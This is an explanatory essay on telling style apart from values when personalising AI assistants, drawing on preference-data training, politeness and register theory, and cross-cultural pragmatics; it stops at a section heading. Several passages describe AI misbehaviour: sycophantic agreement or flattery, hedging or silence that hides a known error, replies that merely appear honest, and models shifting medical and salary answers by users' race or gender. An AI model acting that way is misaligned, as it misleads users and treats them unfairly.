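# Telling Differences of Style from Differences of Values When AI Assistants Are Personalised

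## Style and values in an assistant's reply

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that writes text in response to text. It could answer most requests in many ways, and people disagree about which are better. Part of the disagreement is about manner, such as how formal or long a reply should be, and part is about what the assistant should claim, advise or refuse. Developers have begun to personalise assistants, which means fitting the replies to each user. *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment* (2024), a journal article on the idea, starts from the premise that users differ both in the conversational norms they like and in their values and political beliefs. It leaves open how far personalisation should go and who should decide. The distinction between manner and values matters because few people would mind if one user's assistant were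 curt and another's chatty, but it is harder to defend giving two users opposite advice on the same facts.

Suppose a user writes that their father can no longer live alone, and asks whether to leave their job to care for him. Dilemmas like this are common. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, sampled 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found that a quarter of the requests for personal advice involved a conflict between values. Here are four replies the assistant might give.

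| | Advice favours family duty | Advice favours the user's career |
|---|---|---|
| **Gentle** | I'm so sorry to hear about your father. My advice is to leave the job. He needs care, and giving it yourself matters more than your career. | I'm so sorry to hear about your father. My advice is to keep the job. He needs care, but your career matters more than giving it yourself. |
| **Blunt** | Leave the job. He needs care, and giving it yourself matters more than your career. | Keep the job. He needs care, but your career matters more than giving it yourself. |

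The two replies in each column give the same advice in different styles. Style means the features of a reply that can change while its claims, advice and refusals stay the same. The two replies in each row share a tone and every fact about the father, but differ in which consideration they put first. This is a value disagreement, meaning a difference over what an assistant should treat as good, fair, permitted or more important. The definition includes "more important" because two users may both care about family and achievement but want opposite answers, depending on which they rank higher. Poole and Jahanbakhsh use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, in which no value is good or bad in itself and people differ only in how they rank them.

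As a working test, a difference between two replies is stylistic if a careful reader would come away from either one with the same beliefs, recommendations and permissions (what the assistant treats as acceptable or will help with). Expressing sympathy about the father passes this test because it changes none of these. The test is easy to fail by accident. Opening the gentle replies with "This is a hard choice" would have been an obvious way to soften them, but their readers would then have learned that the considerations are close, while readers of the blunt replies would not.

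Even replies that an expert offers as a plain example of a difference in style can also differ in the advice they give. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers train assistants, illustrates style with a blunt and a warm reply to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply tells the user to practise the slides a few times, while the warm one recommends a single quick run-through and picking out the one or two points the audience should remember. Anyone who preferred the warm reply may have preferred its plan rather than its tone.

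Some features of a reply, such as hedging, refusal and sometimes bluntness, are hard to classify as style or values because they can change both its manner and its content. These are mixed dimensions. Hedges, the words that weaken a claim or soften its delivery, are the standard example, since "you should probably leave the job" can express courtesy or real doubt. Researchers classify such features differently. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models can follow a user's tastes and values, lists confidence as a style, along with length, reading difficulty and warmth. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) suggests that a user who likes replies to admit uncertainty may value humility about knowledge. Each description probably fits some users.

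### How choices become scores

Developers learn about users' tastes largely from preference data, which are records of which replies people chose or how they rated them. In the usual arrangement, as Lambert describes it, a person sees a prompt with two replies and marks the better one, often on a scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some projects instead ask for a score from 1 to 5 on each reply, and many products collect a thumbs up or down. The judges may be paid annotators or ordinary users rating replies in their own conversations. Training then tends to discard the finer grades and keep only the prompt, the preferred reply and the rejected one. The preferred reply may still be incorrect, since it only had to be judged better than the other.

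From these pairs developers train a reward model. They take a language model and add a small final layer that outputs a single number, the score $r(x, y)$ of reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing one reply over another depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

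Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

Training searches for scores under which the recorded choices would have been likely. For each pair, with $y_c$ the chosen reply and $y_r$ the rejected one, the penalty is

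$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))}}$$

If the reward model scores the chosen reply 2 points above the rejected one, the penalty is about 0.13 and little changes. If it scores the chosen reply 2 points below, the penalty is about 2.13, and training adjusts the model's weights to raise the chosen reply's score and lower the other's. The trained reward model then scores the assistant's replies in place of the annotators, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs.

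That single score has to reflect everything that influenced an annotator, including a reply's warmth, length and advice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls the score a proxy and points out that the data do not determine what it should be beyond the comparisons collected. A later section applies this to the four replies about the father.

The usual reward model also gives each reply a single score for all users. Gârbacea gives the example of a pool in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that split gives the direct answer a score about 0.4 higher, and an assistant trained to raise its score will lean towards directness with all users, including those who prefer caveats. Such splits are common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined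 the individual judgments in two large preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and found that annotators disagreed on 39% and 24% of the pairs. In the samples of conflicts they read, length played a part in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. But a fifth of the MultiPref conflicts also involved two replies that refused in different ways, and 16% involved a refusal on grounds of safety. Those last cases look much more like disagreements about what an assistant may do. Reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained in the standard way favoured one reply about as strongly on the contested pairs as on the agreed ones.

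### Settings, prompts and training

The simplest remedy is to let users say what they want, so that the assistant doesn't have to guess their taste. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes menus that let users turn warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji up or down, and promises "the same capabilities" with a different "vibe". OpenAI also offers ready-made personalities under "Base style and tone", a setting that applies to all of a user's chats unless a saved memory or an instruction in the conversation overrides it. Whether the substance of the replies stays the same when the user changes these settings is an empirical question.

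"Personality" can be confused with "personalisation". In *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems*, the Future of Privacy Forum reserves "personality" for a system's character or voice, which may be the same for everyone, and uses "personalisation" for adaptation to one person. An assistant that is blunt with all its users has a personality, but that doesn't make it personalised.

Personalisation by prompt places text about the user in front of the request. The text might be a few demographic facts, notes saved from earlier chats, or a profile written by another model. This changes the assistant's input but not its weights. Poole and Jahanbakhsh use a version that targets values and leaves style alone. They build each profile from a person's answers to a 57-item questionnaire, which yields a score for each of Schwartz's 19 values. For every request, a model marks which values are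 relevant, and the software multiplies relevance by the person's score and names the top two values in the prompt. If a user ranks care for close others far above achievement, the prompt for the question about the father would include that ranking but nothing about bluntness.

Training on a person's own ratings requires no description of the person, but it does require ratings that researchers can trace to individuals, which most datasets lack. The main exception is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected from 1,500 people in 75 countries in November and December 2023 (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI model should behave. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, some on any topic they liked and some on matters of personal value or local controversy.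 Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. The best-rated model continued the conversation, offering two replies at each further turn. The researchers told the models to limit replies to 50 words so that length would not influence the ratings. All the participants spoke English, and the sample leans white, Western and educated.

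Two years later, 530 of these people came back to try models fitted to their own earlier ratings. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each returning participant a learned code, made up of ten strings of numbers that the software places before every prompt, and trained the codes together with the assistant on the PRISM choices. Nobody writes or can read these codes, which hold whatever helped to predict the person's choices, whether a liking for short sentences or a view about duty. In blind comparisons of four opening replies, participants chose the reply from the model with personal codes 31.8% of the time and the reply from a model personalised by prompt 17.7% of the time, where chance would give 25%. Part of that gap was due to style. The prompted model wrote the shortest replies and participants favoured longer ones. Once the researchers adjusted for length, the prompted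 model no longer did significantly worse than an unpersonalised one in choices and rankings.

### Changing the wrong thing

Suppose the user with the ailing father likes plain speech and has no settled view about family and career. Over a few weeks they pick several terse replies, most of which happen to recommend putting work first. If the model attributes these picks to a preference for terseness, it will write shorter answers, but if it attributes them to a moral outlook, it will advise the user to keep the job, perhaps in a long and kind reply. The opposite mistake is just as possible. If a user rejects career-first advice because they disagree with it, but all of it was curt, the model may attribute the rejections to tone and give the same advice more warmly.

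Mistakes of style are easier to catch than mistakes of values. A user can tell that a reply is too chatty and ask for less. But a user who receives one recommendation does not see what a better-fitted model would have recommended, so they may not notice that the advice favours values they do not hold.

Some evidence suggests that models confuse the two in practice. Ghate and colleagues built pairs of replies, much like those in the table above, that varied stance and style independently. They gave six reward models (some of them general language models acting as judges) a profile of an invented user's values and tastes. When one reply matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, with no instruction about which should count for more, the models favoured the style match by an average of about 33 percentage points. The profiles contained roughly 200 statements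 about values and only four about style, so the researchers reran the test with four of each, and the preference for style remained. The users were invented, and a real one might sometimes prefer the right tone to the right opinion. Still, a reward model with this preference would be a poor tool for fitting advice to somebody's values.

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, without trying to personalise their answers. They added to the end of each PRISM conversation a question whose right answer should not depend on who was asking, such as whether a symptom calls for a doctor or what starting salary suits a given job and set of qualifications. In some subject areas, the answers to more than half of the questions differed detectably between Black and white users, or between women and men. The models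 suggested lower salaries for non-white users than for white users with the same qualifications.

For the medical and legal topics, the researchers picked the questions on which each model was least certain, and a detectable shift in the odds of a "yes" does not always change the answer. The earlier conversations differed in topic as well as wording, so the title slightly overstates the effect of the way people talk. Even so, a stretch of earlier conversation was enough to shift the models' answers on medicine and pay, though nobody had retrained them or told them anything about the user. This counts against Gârbacea's view that prompts guide surface behaviour but do little to change the underlying reasoning, which would make them a fairly safe way to adjust an assistant's manner.

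## How politeness and register shape wording

People seldom decide how to say something separately from what to say. Someone who has to tell a colleague about a mistake decides how gently to put it and, often at the same time, how much of the mistake to mention. Theories of politeness explain how speakers adjust their wording to each other's feelings and standing, and theories of register explain how they adjust it to the situation. Linguists developed these theories to describe people, but the theories also help identify when an AI assistant's softer wording becomes a different message.

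### Face and the weight of an act

In *Politeness*, Brown and Levinson (1987) compared Tamil in south India, Tzeltal in Mayan communities in Mexico, and English in England and the United States. They found that speakers of these unrelated languages soften their words in very similar ways. They traced the similarity to face, which consists of a person's wish to be approved of (positive face) and wish to act without interference (negative face).

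Many ordinary acts threaten face. A request threatens the hearer's negative face because it asks for their time or effort, while a criticism or a disagreement threatens their positive face. Brown and Levinson order a speaker's options from the most exposed to the most cautious. A teaching exercise, *social interaction and face*, illustrates them with a person who is waiting for a bus and has no money:

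1. **Bald on record:** make the request as directly as possible ("Give me some money!").
2. **Positive politeness:** make it openly, with a show of friendship ("Be a pal, and lend me something till tomorrow").
3. **Negative politeness:** make it openly, but apologise or leave the hearer a way out ("I'm sorry to trouble you, but could I possibly borrow some money").
4. **Off record:** drop a hint ("Oh no, I'm out of cash").
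5. **Silence:** ask for nothing, and walk home.

A speaker is "on record" when their intention is plain. A speaker who goes off record "cannot be held to a particular intent" (University of Southampton, *Face Threatening Acts*, 2009). The person at the bus stop, for example, could claim to have been grumbling.

Which option a speaker picks depends on how weighty the act is. For an act $x$ by speaker $S$ towards hearer $H$, the weight is

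$$W_x = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R_x$$

Here $D$ is the social distance between the two people, $P$ is the power the hearer has over the speaker, and $R$ is how much of an imposition their culture considers the act. Each is a small number, and the larger the total, the further down the list the speaker goes. Borrowing a pen from a friend might come to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and asking the head of the company for a month's leave to 4 + 5 + 4 = 13. Brown and Levinson thought simple addition worked surprisingly well, though they allowed that the true combination might be more complex. They also recognised that people drop politeness in emergencies, such as when shouting that a car is coming, because speed matters more.

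### One correction, worked through

Suppose a user asks an assistant to proofread a report for their manager. The report says that sales rose by 50%, from 200 to 250, but the true increase is 25%. The assistant could handle the mistake in several ways.

| Strategy | Reply | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| **Bald on record** | The rise from 200 to 250 is 25%, not 50%. Change it. | The error and the right figure |
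| **Positive politeness** | Good work on this report! Let's fix one figure: the rise from 200 to 250 is 25%, not 50%. | The same, plus a favourable opinion of the report |
| **Negative politeness (apology)** | Sorry to be fussy, but could you change one figure? The rise from 200 to 250 is 25%, not 50%. | The error and the right figure |
| **Negative politeness (hedge)** | I may be wrong, but could the rise from 200 to 250 be closer to 25%? | That there may be an error |
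| **Off record** | Managers often check percentages by hand. | Perhaps nothing |
| **Silence** | The assistant fixes the spelling and leaves the figure alone. | Nothing, and the user may take the figure to be right |

Some forms of negative politeness lose information. An apology for interrupting leaves the arithmetic unchanged, but a hedge makes it sound uncertain when 50 divided by 200 has an exact answer. Brown and Levinson class both as negative politeness, so an instruction to use more of it does not settle whether the content will change. Positive politeness carries a smaller risk. "Good work" is also a claim, and it misleads the user if the report is poor.

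Hints work better for requests than for corrections. A friend at the bus stop who hears "I'm out of cash" can tell that the speaker wants a loan and offer one, which reflects well on both of them. But the user with the report has no reason to suspect a mistake, so a remark about managers does little to help them find it.

### Who decides what is an imposition

$R$ depends more on outside information than any other term in the formula. For acts that threaten positive face, Brown and Levinson tie it to the gap between the hearer's preferred self-image and the image the act presents. A user who prides themselves on being good with numbers loses more face from the correction than one who jokes about being hopeless at maths. Setting $R$ therefore requires knowing which qualities people prize and which matters they regard as their own business.

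Two users each ask for a week of dinner recipes and mention that they drink a bottle of wine most evenings. One would regard any comment on the wine as an intrusion, which makes $R$ high and points to a hint or silence. The other thinks that anyone who notices a danger to your health ought to mention it, which makes $R$ low and points to a plain warning. They may like exactly the same tone, but they disagree about what an assistant is permitted to raise, which is a difference of values. Brown and Levinson's model can turn each view into suitable wording, but it takes the view as an input. Pizziconi, in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, counts the "relative 'neglect'" of $R$ among the model's weak points.

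The other two terms are also hard to estimate for an assistant. It isn't obvious how distant a user is from a program they talk to every day, or which of them has power over the other. Because the theory adds the three terms together, one can't tell from the wording which of them mattered. A distant user with a trivial mistake ($D = 4$, $P = 1$, $R = 1$) and a familiar user with an embarrassing one ($D = 1$, $P = 1$, $R = 4$) both score 6, so the theory predicts the same degree of caution. A user who keeps choosing deferential corrections might want a formal relationship, might expect to be treated as the senior party, or might find corrections painful, and only in the last case are they likely to want fewer corrections.

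### Objections to the theory

Brown and Levinson presented face as universal, and some of the strongest criticism came from scholars of Japanese. Yoshiko Matsumoto argued in 1988 that the wish to protect one's own territory "seems alien to Japanese", whose speakers care more about their place in a group. Pizziconi recounts Matsumoto's example of the sentence "today is Saturday", which a Japanese speaker can end with *da*, *desu* or *de gozaimasu*, depending on who is listening. All three versions state the same fact, which threatens nobody, but the speaker must still choose between them. If every such ending repairs a threat to face, then every sentence contains a threat, which is hard to believe. Matsumoto also pointed to a standard greeting that is polite even though it imposes on the hearer by literally asking them to treat the speaker favourably.

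Sachiko Ide drew a broader distinction in 1989, between volition, in which speakers choose a strategy to get something done, and discernment (*wakimae* in Japanese), in which they follow the form that rank and setting require. In a later article, *Roots of the wakimae aspect of linguistic politeness*, Ide connects discernment to the many Japanese forms that mark a speaker's attitude to the context, and to a sense of self that separates the in-group from outsiders. An assistant that answers in Japanese therefore can't leave politeness out, because even the plainest sentence ending treats the user as a certain kind of acquaintance.

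Yueguo Gu observed in *Politeness Phenomena in Modern Chinese* (1990) that a Chinese host who presses a reluctant guest to stay for dinner is ordinarily being polite, and that a host who gives up after one refusal may seem insincere. On Brown and Levinson's account, by contrast, an invitation threatens negative face because it puts pressure on the guest to accept. Gu also described politeness as a moral norm that society enforces, so that breaking it is a fault in the speaker as well as a tactical error. If Gu is right, even a preference about manner can rest on a view of what people owe each other.

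Pizziconi defends much of the original theory. Japanese speakers take care over matters that belong to the hearer. They may soften the equivalent of "you're getting carried away" into a question, much as English speakers do, and this is hard to explain if personal territory means nothing to them. On this view, the two languages use similar devices but differ in what counts as a loss of face and how much open attention it needs. But Pizziconi agrees with the critics that Brown and Levinson made too much of threats and calculation and too little of fixed norms. This partial defence seems right, because distance and power could account for the choice between *da* and *desu*, but "Today is Saturday" remains a counterexample to the idea that politeness always repairs some damage.

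In *Principles of Pragmatics* (1983), Geoffrey Leech proposed a set of politeness maxims, including tact, modesty, approbation (keep criticism of the hearer to a minimum) and agreement (keep disagreement to a minimum). He contrasted them with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should be truthful and informative. An assistant that followed only the agreement maxim would be sycophantic, meaning it would agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. Critics objected that a theorist could invent a new maxim for each new habit of speech, and Leech later grouped the maxims under one general strategy.

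Spencer-Oatey (2008), in *Culturally Speaking*, treats the wish not to be imposed on as a matter of what she calls sociality rights, rather than face. These rights are people's beliefs about the treatment they are entitled to from others. In the sales report example, silence is the safest option for face on Brown and Levinson's list, but a user who asked for proofreading is entitled to hear about the error. Brown and Levinson could fairly answer that asking for corrections lowers $R$, but the entitlement explains why it does.

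Theorists may disagree partly over what "politeness" means. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, argues that they could settle part of the dispute by separating the everyday notion from the technical one. Penelope Brown's later review of the field, *Politeness and impoliteness* (2017), describes a move towards treating politeness as something people negotiate as they interact, and ratings of single replies capture little of that negotiation.

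### A speaker with three goals

In *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (2020), Yoon, Tessler, Goodman and Frank built a model of the tension between kindness and honesty that makes numerical predictions. Participants imagined someone giving feedback on a performance, such as a talk or a song. This person had privately rated the performance from 0 to 3 hearts and wanted to be informative, kind, or both. Participants chose one of eight remarks for this person to make, each combining "was" or "wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing".

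In the model, a speaker who considers a remark $u$ about a performance of true quality $s$ gives it the utility

$$U(u) = \omega_{\text{inf}} \ln P(s \mid u) + \omega_{\text{soc}} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid u)\,V(s') + \omega_{\text{pres}} \ln P(\varphi \mid u) - C(u)$$

The first term rewards a remark that leads the listener to the true rating, since $P(s \mid u)$ is the probability the listener gives that rating after hearing the remark. The next rewards a remark that leaves the listener expecting a rating they would enjoy, with $V$ measuring how much they would enjoy each one. The term with $\varphi$ rewards a remark that leads the listener to infer the mixture of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to appear to be aiming for, and $\varphi$ is that mixture. $C$ is a penalty for extra words. The three weights $\omega$ set the importance of informing, being kind and appearing to be both, and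 the speaker is more likely to choose remarks with higher utility.

This invented example uses only the first two terms to show how the weights work. The performance earned 0 hearts, and $V$ is the number of hearts. The last three columns give each remark's utility as the weight on informing falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and the weight on kindness rises by the same amount.

| Remark | Chance the listener gives to 0 hearts | Hearts the listener expects | Informing 0.8, kindness 0.2 | Informing 0.4, kindness 0.6 | Informing 0.2, kindness 0.8 |
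|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 0.90 | 0.1 | **−0.06** | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| "It wasn't terrible" | 0.20 | 1.2 | −1.05 | **0.08** | 0.64 |
| "It was good" | 0.02 | 2.2 | −2.69 | −0.24 | **0.98** |

After a bad performance, an honest speaker says it was terrible and a very kind one says it was good. A speaker balancing the two says "It wasn't terrible", which raises the listener's hopes without quite ruling out the truth. Participants who wanted to be both informative and kind also tended to choose such negatives. Yoon and colleagues found that the version of their model with all three goals (being informative, being kind and appearing to be both) predicted people's choices better than versions with fewer. The concern for appearances helps explain the vagueness, because a speaker who cannot be fully honest and fully kind at once can still be seen to be trying.

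The kindness term depends entirely on what the listener believes about the performance, so a speaker in this model can please the listener only by making the news look better. Raising an assistant's weight on kindness therefore makes it less accurate whenever the news is bad. The model has no term for a friendly greeting or a word of sympathy that doesn't change the listener's beliefs, which is probably what a user who asks for a warmer assistant wants. The third weight matters too, because annotators can reward only the kindness and honesty they perceive, so a reply that only appears honest may score as well as one that is.

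In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) gave the same task to 11 language models, the newest from late 2024, and added a version with no stated goal. GPT-4o's choices matched people's fairly closely (a rank correlation of 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match), Claude 3.5 Sonnet's less closely (0.41), and the smallest models' hardly at all. Larger models also preferred "wasn't terrible" to "was bad" when they had to be both kind and informative. But when the only goal was to inform, they sometimes kept the softened wording where people chose "was bad".

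When given no goal, GPT-4o answered almost exactly as it did when told to be informative, while Llama 3.3's answers were closest to those it gave when told to pursue both goals together. So an assistant has something like default weights for these goals even if nobody chose them, and two assistants can have different defaults before either has learned anything about its user.

### Register

Politeness theory covers the relationship between speakers more fully than the rest of the situation. Register is the variety of language that suits a situation, such as a legal letter or a chat with a friend. In *Language as Social Semiotic* (1978), Michael Halliday described a situation by its field (what is going on and what the talk is about), its tenor (who is taking part and their relationship to each other) and its mode (the role language plays, including whether people speak or write). Tenor covers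 much of what Brown and Levinson call distance and power.

The correction to the sales report changes with field, tenor and mode. A change of field, from an internal report to audited accounts, requires terms like "misstatement" and probably a note on which other figures are affected. A change of tenor, from a junior colleague to the finance director, alters the form of address and the amount of deference. A change of mode, from a screen to a voice assistant in a car, makes a table useless and requires short sentences. Much of this is style, but the note on the other figures is new content that the accountant needs, so register, like hedging, is a mixed dimension.

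Douglas Biber devised a way to measure register and described it in *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988). He took 481 English texts of 23 kinds, from telephone calls to official documents, and counted 67 features in each, such as contractions, nouns, passives and the word "you". He converted the counts to rates per thousand words so that he could compare long and short texts. He then used factor analysis, which finds groups of features that rise and fall together, to reduce the 67 features to a handful of dimensions. Factor analysis doesn't explain why features go together, so Biber had to read the texts to work that out, and he named the dimensions accordingly.

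The first dimension runs from "involved" to "informational". Contractions, present-tense verbs, "you", and verbs like "think" and "feel" mark the involved end, while nouns, prepositions and long words mark the informational end. To score a text, the analyst measures how many standard deviations each feature's frequency is above or below its average, then adds the values for the involved features and subtracts those for the informational ones. For example, using just three features, a text with contractions 2 standard deviations above average, "you" 1 above and nouns 1.5 below would score 2 + 1 − (−1.5) = 4.5. On the full scale, face-to-face conversation averages about 35 and official documents about −18.

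One stored style is therefore a poor summary of a person. Personal letters average about 20 on this dimension and academic prose about −15, so someone who writes to a friend in the morning and works on a journal article in the afternoon may move some 35 points in a day without any change of taste. Their average would be around 2, roughly the score of a prepared speech, and would suit neither task. A single tone setting like OpenAI's has this weakness unless the user or the model adjusts it to the situation. A better profile would record what the person likes in each situation, though that requires more evidence about each user.

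People also change register when they talk to a machine. Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026), in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, analysed 30 conversations from an experiment in which people followed recipes with the help of a chat assistant. Using categories adapted from Leech, they found that 16 of the 30 users were "hyper-efficient", typing things like "next" and rarely thanking the assistant. Only one was consistently very polite, and even that user never typed "please". Earlier research they review suggests that people keep their softer phrasing for other humans. A model that infers a user's taste from their typing may therefore mistake the way they give orders to software for a wish for curt replies.

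A user's manner can also affect what an assistant tells them. Elsweiler and colleagues simulated 18,000 cooking conversations, with one language model playing users of different styles and another playing the assistant. Users who engaged with the assistant got replies up to 90% longer than hyper-efficient users did, with up to 38% more pieces of information. Engaged users also asked more questions, which may explain some of the extra information, and someone busy cooking may prefer a short reply. But a person who types tersely to save time may not want less information.

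### Assistants beside human writers

The eight fixed remarks in the feedback experiment left little room for tact, so Zhao and Hawkins ran it again with free wording. They collected feedback from 156 people and from three of the better models, which they told to be brief. Another 156 people compared the results and preferred the model's reply to the human one in 66% of trials. When a performance was bad, the models often paired a compliment with a suggestion, which can be both kind and informative, unlike "wasn't terrible".

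The models also kept using hedges and other forms of negative politeness even in praise, whereas people used fewer of them as performances improved. Zhao and Hawkins worry that listeners will hear hedged praise as faint praise, in which case a habit of style would change the message, but they did not test what listeners understood. They suspect that the models hedge this way because they were trained to avoid harm.

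That preference for the models' replies is hard to explain. The replies people chose and the ones they rejected did not differ significantly in their mix of politeness strategies, and a classifier given numerical summaries of the replies could tell them apart only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Zhao and Hawkins guess that the judges ignored the speaker's goal and the number of hearts and picked whichever reply sounded nicer.

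The models' vocabulary was a little more formal too, with "fabulous" and "excellent" where people wrote "awesome" and "great". Reinhart and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, found deeper differences when they applied Biber's features to text by GPT-4o and several versions of Llama 3. Models trained to follow instructions wrote in a dense, noun-heavy style and used present participial clauses (such as "showing a clear rise" at the end of a sentence) two to five times as often as people. Versions of Llama without that training wrote more like people, which suggests that the style comes largely from the training that turns a language model into an assistant. The gap appeared even though the models were continuing texts that people had started.

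## Differences between cultures in directness, word meaning and rating habits

Suppose a developer asks people in Poland and England to rate, from 1 to 10, a reply to the user with the ailing father: "Leave the job. Doing both would be quite hard." Suppose also that the Polish average is 7 and the English average is 5. This gap could have any of four sources, or several at once, so it doesn't by itself show that Poles care more about family.

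| Source | What may be happening | Test |
|---|---|---|
| **Word meaning** | The Polish word for "quite" is stronger, so Polish raters read a clearer warning. | Ask raters what the reply means, without asking whether they like it. |
| **Norms of expression** | "Leave the job" sounds rude in English and ordinary in Polish. | Keep the advice the same and vary the wording. |
| **Scale use** | A Polish 7 and an English 5 express the same opinion. | Have the same people rate a shared set of other replies, or choose between two. |
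| **Values** | Polish raters are more likely to think that family should come first. | Keep the tone the same and vary the advice. |

A difference in word meaning or norms of expression is a reason to reword the reply, but the reply doesn't need to change if people only use rating scales differently. Only a difference in values raises the question of whether users in different countries should get different advice. Readers of a comparison across countries, such as the five-country preference survey in a later section, need to work out which of these differences it reflects.

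### Word meaning

People who share a language can understand the same word differently. In *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025) studied how British and American readers understand "slightly", "kind of", "quite", "very" and "extremely". In their first experiment, 49 people read short scenes and rated what the speaker meant. In one scene, Amy thanks a friend for baking tips by saying "You've been very helpful", and participants rated how helpful she found the tips. The experiment used seven adjectives, with and without each modifier, which let the researchers measure how much a modifier added for each person.

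"Quite" added 0.28 standard deviations less for British readers than for American readers, and "very" added 0.28 more. The other three modifiers showed no reliable difference. British readers might have discounted "quite" as politeness, so in a second experiment the tips were described by a narrator, who had no reason to be polite. The gap for "very" closed but the gap for "quite" remained, which suggests that "quite" has a different literal meaning in the two countries. In a third experiment, participants rated how polite each remark was, and differences between the countries in these ratings did not explain the differences in interpretation.

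The researchers then extended the model of polite speech by Yoon and colleagues, in which a speaker weighs being informative and kind against the cost of extra words. Here a listener hears the words $w$ and works back to the state $s$ (how helpful the tips really were):

$$P(s \mid w) \propto P(w \mid s)\,P(s)$$

$P(w \mid s)$ is the chance that the speaker would choose those words if $s$ were true, and $P(s)$ is how likely $s$ seemed beforehand. Each modifier's literal meaning is a range on the scale, with a lower and an upper limit. The researchers fitted versions of the model that let different parts vary between the countries, and compared them using AIC and BIC. Both measures reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters, though BIC penalises extra parameters more heavily. Lower scores are better on both.

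| What may differ between the countries | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22,530 | 22,622 |
| Weight on kindness | 22,532 | 22,629 |
| Weight on informing, and cost of extra words | 22,507 | 22,611 |
| Meaning of "quite" | 22,485 | **22,590** |
| All word meanings | 22,491 | 22,656 |
| Everything | **22,448** | 22,631 |

Machino and colleagues prefer the version of the model in which everything differs, and conclude that meanings and habits of speech both play a part. By BIC, however, that version does worse than the one with no differences at all, and the version in which only "quite" differs does best. The result for "quite" is therefore fairly secure, but the result for habits of speech depends on the choice of measure. The weight on kindness made almost no difference to the fit, though the model used a single politeness norm for each country and so may have averaged out differences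 within countries.

British readers gave "quite" a weaker meaning only with negative adjectives such as "difficult" and "concerned", the kind an assistant needs for warnings. If an assistant tells a user in Leeds and a user in Boston that "this will be quite difficult", the user in Leeds will probably read it as a milder warning. The assistant would have to word the warning differently for each user to give both the same message.

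### How directly people make requests

The largest early comparison of directness was the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project, which Shoshana Blum-Kulka, Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper reported in *Cross-Cultural Pragmatics* (1989). The researchers used a discourse completion task, a short written dialogue with one turn missing. In one item, a student wants a flatmate to clean up the kitchen, which the flatmate left in a mess the night before. Participants, mostly university students, wrote what the student would say. Because everyone had to make the same request, the answers differed only in wording.

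The researchers picked out the part of each answer that made the request and coded it on a nine-point scale of directness. The scale has three broad bands:

- **Direct:** the wording states the request openly ("Clean up the kitchen", "I want you to clean up").
- **Conventionally indirect:** the speaker uses a standard formula, usually a question about ability or willingness ("Could you clean up?").
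- **Hints:** the hearer has to infer the request ("The kitchen is in a bit of a state").

They coded greetings, reasons and softening words separately, since "Clean up, would you, love?" is direct but hardly cold.

Blum-Kulka and House compared requests in five languages and found that conventionally indirect forms were the most common in all of them. The share of direct requests ranged from roughly 40% among speakers of Argentinian Spanish and a third among Hebrew speakers to about 10% among speakers of Australian English, with German and Canadian French in between. Directness also depended on the situation, with more direct wording when a police officer told a driver to move a car than when someone asked neighbours for a lift.

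Later work extended the pattern to other languages. Chalupnik's *Realisation of requests and criticisms in Polish and British English* lists Greek, Polish and Russian alongside Spanish and Hebrew as languages whose speakers use direct strategies more. But these speakers are not necessarily less polite. Ogiermann's *Politeness and in-directness across cultures* compares English, German, Polish and Russian requests and argues that cultures interpret the link between indirectness and politeness differently. *On Apologising in Negative and Positive Politeness Cultures* points out that making an apology more indirect does not make it more polite. In 1987, Blum-Kulka found that both Hebrew and English speakers rated hints as less polite than "could you" questions, perhaps because the hearer of a hint has to work out what is being requested.

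The completion task has two weaknesses. People write what they think they would say, which may be tidier than what they actually say. The task also requires them to make the request, so it can't show whether they would have thought it acceptable to ask.

### Thomas's two kinds of failure

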